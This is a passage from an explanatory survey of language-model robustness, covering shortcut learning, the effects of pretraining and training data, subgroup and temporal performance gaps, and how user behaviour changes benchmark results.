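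The researchers suggest that format is a better explanation. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so a test on either may mostly measure how well a model handles unusual text layout. Two of the ten models scored exactly 89.25% on SQuAD, but the first scored 35.85% on SearchQA and the second 19.05%. Their average shortcut reliance was similar, at 3.6% and 4.1%. On AdversarialQA, the second model was ahead by four points. Someone whose documents resemble SearchQA's would have good reason to choose the first model, but its SearchQA score doesn't show that it is better at reading comprehension.

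Averaging the five OOD scores gave a τ of 0.76, only slightly better than SQuAD alone and slightly worse than TriviaQA alone. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that one well-chosen dataset can be more informative than an average. But they had to measure shortcut reliance directly to identify the best dataset, and a researcher who has done that no longer needs an OOD score to estimate that reliance. The direct measurement also covers only five shortcuts that earlier researchers had found, so a model could avoid all five and still rely on one that nobody has described.

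## Training-data experiments: whether more data makes models more robust

A common remedy for a model that fails on unfamiliar text is to train it on more data. That can mean more labelled examples from the same source, labelled examples from more varied sources, or more pretraining text. These changes can have opposite effects on how much the model relies on a shortcut.

### Three kinds of "more data"

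In the invented movie reviews, naming the director points to the right label 90% of the time, and a model that reads the reviews is right 85% of the time. Collecting ten times as many reviews from the same website changes neither figure, so the shortcut is still more accurate than reading. A larger sample can even let a model learn shortcuts that are too rare to appear in a small one. If one review in 2,000 names a particular director, and 90% of those reviews are positive, a training set of 1,000 reviews will probably contain none of them, but a set of 100,000 will contain about 50, enough for a model to learn the pattern. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from SNLI, where a model that never sees the word "cat" in training cannot learn that it is a clue for contradiction.

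More varied examples weaken the shortcut. If half of the training reviews came from a website where the director's name gives the right answer only 50% of the time, the shortcut would be right on 70% of reviews overall, and reading the reviews would work better. More pretraining text leaves the shortcut right 90% of the time but may make the model better at reading reviews. If its reading accuracy rose to 95%, the model would do best by ignoring the name.

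More data from the same source can also help because it contains more examples on which the shortcut fails, even though their share stays the same. Experiments are needed to determine how these effects balance. In one experiment, Awadalla and colleagues found that effective robustness fell as they fine-tuned GPT models on more SQuAD examples.

### Pretrained models against older ones

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared BERT and related models with older models that had learned only a fixed representation of each word from unlabelled text, or had not used unlabelled text at all. They trained the models on one part of a dataset and tested them on another part, or on a similar dataset from a different source. The table gives the score on familiar data, then on unfamiliar data. The older network in the table is an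 LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time.

| Training data → unfamiliar test | Older network | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of image captions → video captions | 79.8 → 43.1 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Similarity of headlines → sentences from news articles | 69.9 → 25.4 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Sentiment of IMDb reviews → SST-2 | 91.3 → 79.9 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
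| Sentiment of reviews of American → Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 88.4 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

(The first two rows give correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The others give accuracy.)

The IMDb row is the clearest evidence for pretraining. The older network and BERT-Base scored within half a point of each other on IMDb reviews, but BERT-Base scored nearly eight points higher on SST-2, so its advantage there did not come from a higher in-distribution score. The restaurant row shows little because even the older network's score held up when the cuisine changed. Making the model larger didn't reduce the drop, as BERT-Large and BERT-Base both lost 4.3 points from IMDb to SST-2.

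The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because the word representations in the older network came from about 840 billion tokens, while BERT trained on about 3 billion. Those representations capture only what each word tends to mean on its own, but BERT also learned how words combine, so what a model can learn from its text matters too.

Pretrained models were also better at recognising unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and colleagues gave SST-2 classifiers text that was not a movie review, such as newsgroup posts, and flagged any input the classifier had low confidence on. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar text, BERT-Base wrongly flagged 33% of ordinary reviews on average, compared with 85% for the older network. RoBERTa flagged 43%, so its larger corpus gave no advantage on this measure.

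Pretraining may not help with every kind of change. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models on noisy data and found that the pretrained ones were less robust than the older designs.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why pretrained models resist shortcuts. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. They also fine-tuned models to recognise duplicate questions from Quora and tested them on PAWS, whose pairs share their words but often differ in meaning. One PAWS pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

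| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base, not pretrained | None | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-Base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-Large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS well above the 50% expected from guessing, but it barely helped on PAWS. Tu and colleagues traced both results to the counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. They counted 727 MultiNLI training pairs, about 0.2% of the total, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. (The HANS paper counted 261, presumably because it matched words differently.)

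To test whether these pairs mattered, they removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models were close to guessing, like the models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, the models were apparently also learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

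Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalise from rare counterexamples but does not let it extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. When they fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each of the challenge sets HANS and PAWS, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on PAWS. PAWS was harder because its sentences are longer and more complex, so a model needs more counterexamples.

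Adding varied data from related tasks made the existing counterexamples more useful. BERT-Base scored 45.9% on PAWS after training on Quora, MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS together, up from 36.1% with Quora alone, and its Quora accuracy hardly changed. But the PAWS score dropped to 38.2% when Tu and colleagues left 228 counterexamples out of the Quora data, compared with 44.3% when they left out 228 random Quora pairs. Most of the gain from adding hundreds of thousands of examples therefore depended on those 228 counterexamples, which were already in the Quora data.

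Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT-Base reached its final accuracy on MultiNLI after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped when the benchmark score levelled off would have ended up with a less robust model. In the study by Teney and colleagues, out-of-distribution accuracy on tissue samples could peak before in-distribution accuracy did, so a developer who waited for the in-distribution peak could have stopped too late.

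### How much pretraining it takes to prefer grammar

*Learning Which Features Matter* tests the same trade-off under tighter control, with 20 artificial classification tasks. In each task, two rules both explain all the training labels. For example, every sentence with label 1 might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while sentences with label 0 have neither. The two rules give different labels for the test sentences, so a model's answers show whether it learned the grammatical rule or the superficial one.

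The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples that fit only the grammatical rule. They used RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of text.

| Pretraining words | Counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | No complete switch even with 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
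| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Sometimes none |

More pretraining text reduced the number of counterexamples needed, mainly by making models more likely to choose grammatical features over superficial ones. Even models with little pretraining could usually learn a grammatical feature when it alone predicted the label, although two of the four features took at least 100 million words of pretraining text. Among the superficial features, the models often relied on capital letters but rarely on sentence length.

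Counterexamples make up about 0.2% of MultiNLI, which is within the range where the 1-billion-word model switched. The comparison is loose because real inference requires much more than spotting a verb ending. As with RoBERTa's learning curves, the largest corpus was also the most varied, so its variety could explain the stronger preference for grammar in the last row.

### Models that need fewer labelled examples

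If exposure to a benchmark's training data teaches shortcuts, a model that needs less of that data might be more robust. Liu and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets for natural language inference (NLI), sentiment analysis and question answering. To measure effective robustness, they fine-tuned each model on samples of different sizes and interpolated between the results to compare models at equal in-distribution scores.

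| Change to the model | Average robustness in NLI | In sentiment analysis | In question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on 1 billion tokens instead of 10 million | Better | Better | About the same |
| Larger model | About the same | Better | About the same |
| Fine-tuning with the task worded as a prompt | Better, up to about 1,000 examples | Better, up to about 130 examples | Not tested |

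Each of these changes reduced the number of labelled examples a model needed, but only some made it more robust. The pretraining comparison mostly isolates the amount of text, because the smaller and larger corpora mixed encyclopedia articles and books in nearly the same proportions. It is therefore good evidence that more text from the same kinds of sources can improve robustness on two of the tasks, though a larger sample of books still covers more subjects.

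The result for larger models in NLI seems to conflict with the table from Tu and colleagues, where BERT-Large beat BERT-Base on HANS by nearly nine points. But BERT-Large also scored higher on MultiNLI, which Tu and colleagues did not adjust for. They also looked at HANS alone, while Liu and colleagues averaged several test sets.

Some datasets departed from the average here too. More pretraining text improved robustness on a set of biomedical questions but left average question-answering robustness unchanged. Larger models trained on the single sentences of SST-2 were less robust on IMDb's full-length reviews. Their SST-2 scores rose but their IMDb scores did not, because extra size didn't help them handle longer text.

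Liu and colleagues also tested models that had seen no labelled examples from the benchmark. On unfamiliar data, these models did no better than expected from the trend for prompt-style fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Avoiding a benchmark's training data is therefore not enough to make a model robust.

### The choice of pretraining text

Two corpora of the same size can also produce models with different strengths. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked at how a model's prediction loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one thing at a time: the pretraining corpus, the design, the size, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) or the training settings. On a scatter plot of two losses, the checkpoints from one training setup usually followed a curve of this form:

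loss on test ≈ K × (loss on reference text − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus could reach on the two datasets, and K and κ set the steepness and bend of the curve. The formula extends the power law with a floor by replacing the amount of data with loss on other text. Training on a different corpus moved models to a different curve. Model size and training settings had almost no effect on the curve, and model design and tokenizer usually had little.

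The table compares two very different designs. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba keeps a running summary of the text it has processed. Each model had about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 is a more general web collection, and the Pile mixes many kinds of text. The last three columns show the loss on the correct answers to questions about everyday events (HellaSwag), physical common sense (PIQA) and school science (ARC-Easy).

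| Pretraining corpus | Design | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 |

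The models trained on the Pile and on C4 predicted FineWeb-Edu text about equally well, but the C4 models did better on everyday events and physical common sense, and the Pile models did better on school science. One could not have predicted these differences from a single loss figure. Mamba and Llama models trained on the same corpus scored nearly the same on HellaSwag and PIQA.

ARC-Easy is an exception to the claim that design hardly matters. Among models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss was 0.46 lower than Llama's, a larger difference than that between the Pile and C4. The main comparisons average several tests, which smooths out such differences.

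Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the corpus to suit the model's final use and can choose the model's design for efficiency. The evidence is strongest for small models that have had only pretraining. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. One Mamba model's loss on a harder set of science questions followed the curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

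### Likely and unlikely text

If the corpus matters this much, a model should do better on tasks and wordings that resemble it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with tasks that have one definite answer, so the probability of the text should not matter. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | What varied | More common text or task | Rarer text or task |
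| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | The sentence to encode | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

The cipher shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, the most common shift online. With a shift of 12, which is less than a hundredth as common in web text, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

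The mistake is fluent English, which fits a model that combines the evidence in the coded text with how likely each word is in ordinary writing. Suppose the coded text favours the correct but rare word over a common one by 9 to 1, but the common word is 100 times as likely in that position. The combined odds favour the common word by about 11 to 1, so the model writes the wrong word. When the correct answer is likely, the same word probabilities help the model and can hide weak decoding.

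These figures are dated, since GPT-4 came out in early 2023. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better on many of the tasks but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways. There is some evidence of further progress. In the 2026 test by Golikov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy on mathematics problems with the words in reverse order. But those prompts become ordinary problems once the model restores the word order, so the input is unlikely but the decoded text is likely. The test doesn't cover unlikely answers, which McCoy and colleagues found hurt performance more than unlikely inputs did.

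### True and false statements in unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether unfamiliar wording also affects how a model handles facts internally. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes each statement. They also asked the models directly whether the statements were true. They tested ten open models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

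The score for each method is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing. On simple statements in their original wording, all three methods scored at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Haller and colleagues then added typing errors and stray punctuation or changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. For these changes, larger rises in perplexity came with larger drops in the separation between true and false statements.

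The researchers retrained the probes on the altered statements, so the loss did not come merely from using an old probe on new wording. The decline also occurred when the test included only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so a correct benchmark answer did not indicate that the separation would survive a change of wording. The effect of model size depended on the method. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least robust model when tested with probes, while direct questioning suggested a slight benefit from size.

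Familiarity predicted only some of the losses. Translating the statements into French or Spanish sharply reduced the separation without raising perplexity. The topics with the lowest perplexity were also not reliably the most robust. Statements about US history were familiar but fragile, and less familiar statements about electrical engineering held up better.

The changes were also artificial, as Haller and colleagues acknowledge. Typing errors make a statement less familiar, but enough of them also make it unreadable, so a person might fail to judge it too. A plain but rare paraphrase would separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of unreadability, but such paraphrases are hard to generate automatically.

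### When the unfamiliar test is already in the corpus

Large corpora usually contain more kinds of text than small ones, so a model trained on more data may score better on out-of-distribution tests only because it has already seen similar text. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions about CNN articles and tested them on questions about *Daily Mail* articles. BERT-Large's score fell from 67.2% to 59.8%, while RoBERTa's rose from 71.5% to 72.2%. RoBERTa was trained on about ten times as much text, but its corpus also added a large collection of news articles. Its advantage could come from the amount of text, the variety, or having already seen similar news stories.

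The reason a model does well on a test matters a great deal for predicting how it will handle text that its training data does not cover, such as a company's private records. It hardly matters to someone whose documents resemble the test. Contamination makes the prediction harder because, even with an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, researchers cannot easily establish that a test is unfamiliar to the model. The usual filters miss most reworded copies.

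A cleaner experiment would pretrain several models on corpora of equal size, each with a different source left out, and test each model on its omitted source. Repeating this at several corpus sizes would show whether more training text improves performance on sources absent from training. The comparison of the Pile, C4 and FineWeb-Edu also holds the amount of text nearly constant, but the three corpora differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one source.

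## Performance in use: subgroups, later text and real users

A model can do worse in use than on its test set even when the task is the same. Users may send it a different mix of cases, and language and facts change after its training data ends. People also phrase their own requests and decide what to do with the answers.

### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a company tests two models on 1,000 customer questions, 900 about domestic orders and 100 about overseas orders. The first model answers 90% of each group correctly. The second answers 95% of the domestic questions correctly but only 45% of the overseas ones. Both models therefore score 90% overall. If the company then expands overseas and the share of overseas questions grows, the second model's overall accuracy will fall while the first's stays at 90%, assuming neither model's accuracy within each group changes.

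| Share of questions about orders from abroad | Even model | Uneven model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (the test set) | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% |

The company could have predicted these figures from the accuracy in each group, provided the questions within each group stay the same. But it needs enough questions per group to estimate accuracy precisely. With 100 questions about foreign orders, the uneven model's 45% accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points.

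Koh, Sagawa and colleagues measured performance differences between subgroups in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts. In one of these, the Civil Comments toxicity dataset, they grouped comments by which of eight identities they mention, such as Christian, Muslim or Black, and by whether they are toxic, which gives 16 overlapping groups. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, averaged 92.2% accuracy but scored 56.0% on its worst group.

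The average is high partly because most of the test comments are harmless. A model that called every comment harmless would average about 90% and score zero on every toxic group. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention less common religions, has 520 of the 133,782 test comments, so getting all of them wrong would lower the average by only 0.4 points.

Giving toxic comments more weight in training raised the worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered the average to 89.8%. A leaderboard that ranked models by average accuracy would have placed the original model higher. The table shows results for a similar model, trained to balance its losses on toxic and harmless comments. The second column is calculated from the published group sizes.

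| Identity mentioned | Share of these comments that are toxic | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The model wrongly flagged about 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. The more often an identity appears in toxic comments, the more readily the model flags a comment that mentions it, as one would expect if it uses the mention as a shortcut. Koh and colleagues caution that comments about some groups may be harder to classify, for example because annotators disagree more about them. Checking this would require training a model on one group alone, but most groups have too few comments. The groups are defined by whom a comment mentions, so the results don't show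 how well the model classifies comments written by members of those groups.

### Differences between individual users

In another WILDS dataset, models predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text. DistilBERT averaged 71.9% accuracy on reviewers who were absent from its training data. Its accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, and was 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

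Scores would vary somewhat between reviewers in any case, because the test has only 75 reviews per person. If all reviewers were equally hard for the model, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. That accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points between the average and the 10th percentile, and the other 11.6 reflect real differences between reviewers.

Unfamiliarity with the reviewers explains little of this spread. On new reviews by people who were in the training data, average accuracy was 74.7% and the 10th percentile was 57.3%, so the gap was almost as wide. Some people's ratings are hard to guess from their reviews. One reviewer complained that a pair of shoes faded very quickly but still gave it five stars. Three training methods designed for distribution shifts failed to raise the 10th percentile.

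Users may also want help with only a small part of the text in a test set. For code completion, Koh and colleagues scored models on the names of functions and classes, which they describe as the most common completions programmers request. These names make up about 12% of the tokens in the test files, while punctuation makes up about a third, so average accuracy over all tokens would be a poor measure of accuracy on the completions people ask for. Accuracy on the names was 75.4% in projects the model had trained on and 67.9% in new ones.

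These gaps are larger than a typical change of users would produce, because Koh and colleagues, like the BOSS researchers, chose datasets with large performance drops. They left out several realistic shifts that reduced performance only a little.

### How evenly benchmarks measure ability

Most benchmarks come without labels for subgroups. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, therefore used clustering to find groups of questions within 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and BoolQ. The clustering puts two questions together if a model's predicted probabilities for them are similar. They then calculated a measure called Harmony for each of 36 open models:

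1. For each group i, take its share of the questions, wᵢ, and the model's accuracy on it, aᵢ.
2. Calculate how close that accuracy is to the model's overall accuracy μ, as Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²). The scale b depends on how far the groups' accuracies typically lie from their median.
3. Multiply wᵢ by Kᵢ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call them pᵢ.
4. With k groups, Harmony is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k.

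Harmony is 1 when all the pᵢ are equal and close to 0 when one group has nearly all the weight. It varied widely between benchmarks. To test whether low Harmony makes a score less dependable, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions very similar to others and recalculated accuracy. Scores on BoolQ stayed fairly stable, while scores on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, often changed significantly. The pattern persisted when they removed the same share of questions from every benchmark, which suggests it wasn't just a result of having removed more from the less even ones.

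Harmony tended to fall with model size in the Qwen and Llama families and to rise with size in Gemma and OLMo, so larger models did not consistently perform more evenly.

Harmony's formula gives it two limitations. First, it can miss how widely scores vary between groups. On a benchmark with three groups of equal size, a model that scores 68%, 70% and 72% has the same Harmony, 0.98, as one that scores 40%, 70% and 100%, because b grows with the spread. Second, Harmony can be low simply because the groups differ in size. If a model is equally accurate on two groups that contain 90% and 10% of the questions, its average score is exactly right for both, but its Harmony is only 0.47. A user who wants to know how badly a model might do on some topic needs the scores for each group.

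Clustering by a model's own predictions might also exaggerate the unevenness, because it may group questions that are difficult for the model in the same way. The researchers repeated the analysis, grouping questions by their text instead. The new Harmony values had a correlation of 0.90 with the originals, so the clustering method probably doesn't explain the main differences between benchmarks.

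Scores for small groups can be misleading too. On MMLU's college physics questions, Qwen3-4B scored 58.8% and Qwen3-8B scored 57.8%, while on special relativity they scored 71.4% and 50.0%. The special relativity scores differ by only three questions (10 and 7 correct out of 14), so the gap may not reflect a large difference in ability.

### Text written after training

Even if users keep asking about the same subjects, the text itself changes. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained language models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. To check whether the later text was simply harder to predict, they trained a second model on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019, and tested both models on the same documents. The table gives perplexity, which is lower for better predictions.

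| Test text | Share of second model's training text from 2018–19 | Perplexity, older training text | Perplexity, with recent text | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News (WMT) | 6.3% | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6% |
| News (larger collection) | 34.8% | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 23.07 | 21.38 | 8% |

The difference grew with each month after the training text ended. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Some of the variation between rows is probably due to how much recent text the second model received.

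New words were especially difficult. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The older model's perplexity on the WMT news was 22 overall but 110 on these words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document and 76 the second time, if the first occurrence was still in the model's context. Text in the prompt can therefore make up for some gaps in the training data.

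The same distinction appeared in question answering. When a model had to name government officials from memory, its accuracy fell sharply as the gap between the end of its training data and the year in question grew. But models trained on data up to the end of 2008 and the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 F1 on questions that came with a 2009 news article containing the answer. This comparison spans only one year, but it suggests that reading comprehension scores may stay valid longer than factual recall scores.

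A model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity but became outdated at the same rate. By late 2019 it did worse than the smaller model trained on recent text. Both models were tiny by current standards, so this comparison alone doesn't show how size affects the rate at which today's models become outdated.

On some tasks, training on older text reduces accuracy only slightly. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from Yelp reviews written up to 2013. On later reviews, a model trained on reviews from that later period beat it by up to 3.1 points. The older model's own scores hid this loss because the later reviews were easier: it was 71.4% accurate on reviews from its training years and 76.0% accurate on later ones. In a similar test on Amazon reviews, the loss was at most 1.1 points.

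### Newer models and training cutoffs

Current models also do worse on recent facts, but the decline doesn't always begin at the training cutoff, the date when the training data ends. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on medical guidelines from different years. Accuracy declined roughly in a straight line from older to newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff, probably because other texts have had more time to repeat and cite the older ones. A developer who extends the training data by a year may therefore still get a model with weak knowledge of that year.

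*LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about dated events and found that one model can have several partial knowledge cutoffs, because developers add information at different stages of training. The cutoff dates that developers state can differ from the measured ones by months or years.

More capable models don't necessarily decline more slowly on questions about later periods. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal question answering, summarises earlier experiments in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on such questions. This may be partly because a high initial score can fall by more.

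The way researchers write questions can also determine whether accuracy drops after a model's training cutoff. In *Test of Time* (2025), a language model wrote questions based on research papers spanning 26 months, and eight leading models showed no drop after their cutoffs. A drop appeared when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. Rewording programming problems without changing their solutions also removed a decline that earlier work had reported. Fill-in-the-blank questions probably depend more on remembering particular text, while other questions let a model work out the answer. Stable accuracy on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that a model's knowledge is current.

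An ageing model can make practical errors if it treats whatever it doesn't recognise as false. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models can tell real academic citations from invented ones. For four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of real citations wrongly flagged as invented rose by 35 to 62 percentage points on recent papers. Changing only the wording of the prompt could move this rate by 10 to 37 points, so the exact figures apply only to the prompts used. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 59.5% of the real recent citations and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 25%, although their training cutoffs are similar. *HALLMARK* attributes this difference to post-training.

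So a score from last year may be a poor basis for choosing a model today. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) proposes treating benchmark results as forecasts of future performance, using evaluations in date order to study how the choice of model changes as the results age.

### People using a model

A benchmark question usually contains everything the model needs, and only the model's answer is scored. A person seeking medical advice may leave out an important symptom, misunderstand the reply or decide not to follow it. The gap between test scores and results in use comes from how people interact with the model as well as from changed inputs.

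In an invented example, a model recommends the right level of care in 90% of cases when it gets a full description. Only 70% of users mention the most important symptom, and without it the model is right 40% of the time. Users act correctly after 80% of the right replies and 10% of the wrong ones.

| What is scored | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| The model's answer to a full description | 90% |
| The model's answer to the user's own description | 75% |
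| The user's decision after reading the answer | 62.5% |

Performance falls by 15 points when descriptions are incomplete, and by another 12.5 because of how people use the replies. A model could recover some of the first loss by asking about the missing symptom, but asking earns no credit on a test that supplies every detail. A clearer explanation might reduce the second loss without changing the model's benchmark score.

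The 62.5% also doesn't show whether the model helped. If people using a web search decided correctly 65% of the time, the model would have been slightly worse than the search. To measure the benefit, researchers can randomly assign people to use the model or their usual resources, give both groups the same cases, and also score the model alone on those cases. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so if their decisions differ by more than chance would explain, access to the model caused the difference.

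Passing uncertain cases to a person may not solve the problem. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which letting a classifier abstain when its confidence was low could lower its accuracy on minority groups. If a model has high confidence in its wrong labels for a group of comments, it will not send those comments to a moderator.

Results from real use measure what matters to users, but their causes are hard to separate. After a company launches a model, its customers may ask about subjects that differ from the benchmark's, mention events after the model's training cutoff, and leave out details, all at the same time. Their questions may also be harder than the test items.

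A company can separate some of these causes by replaying a sample of real requests, with the users' permission. In the medical example, experts would add the missing symptoms to the users' messages and run the model on both versions. The rise from 75% to 90% would show how much incomplete descriptions lowered the score. Adding current documents to the same requests would test how much outdated knowledge contributes to the errors. Finding out why people ignored a correct reply would still require interviews or a new experiment, because replaying the messages changes only what the model receives.
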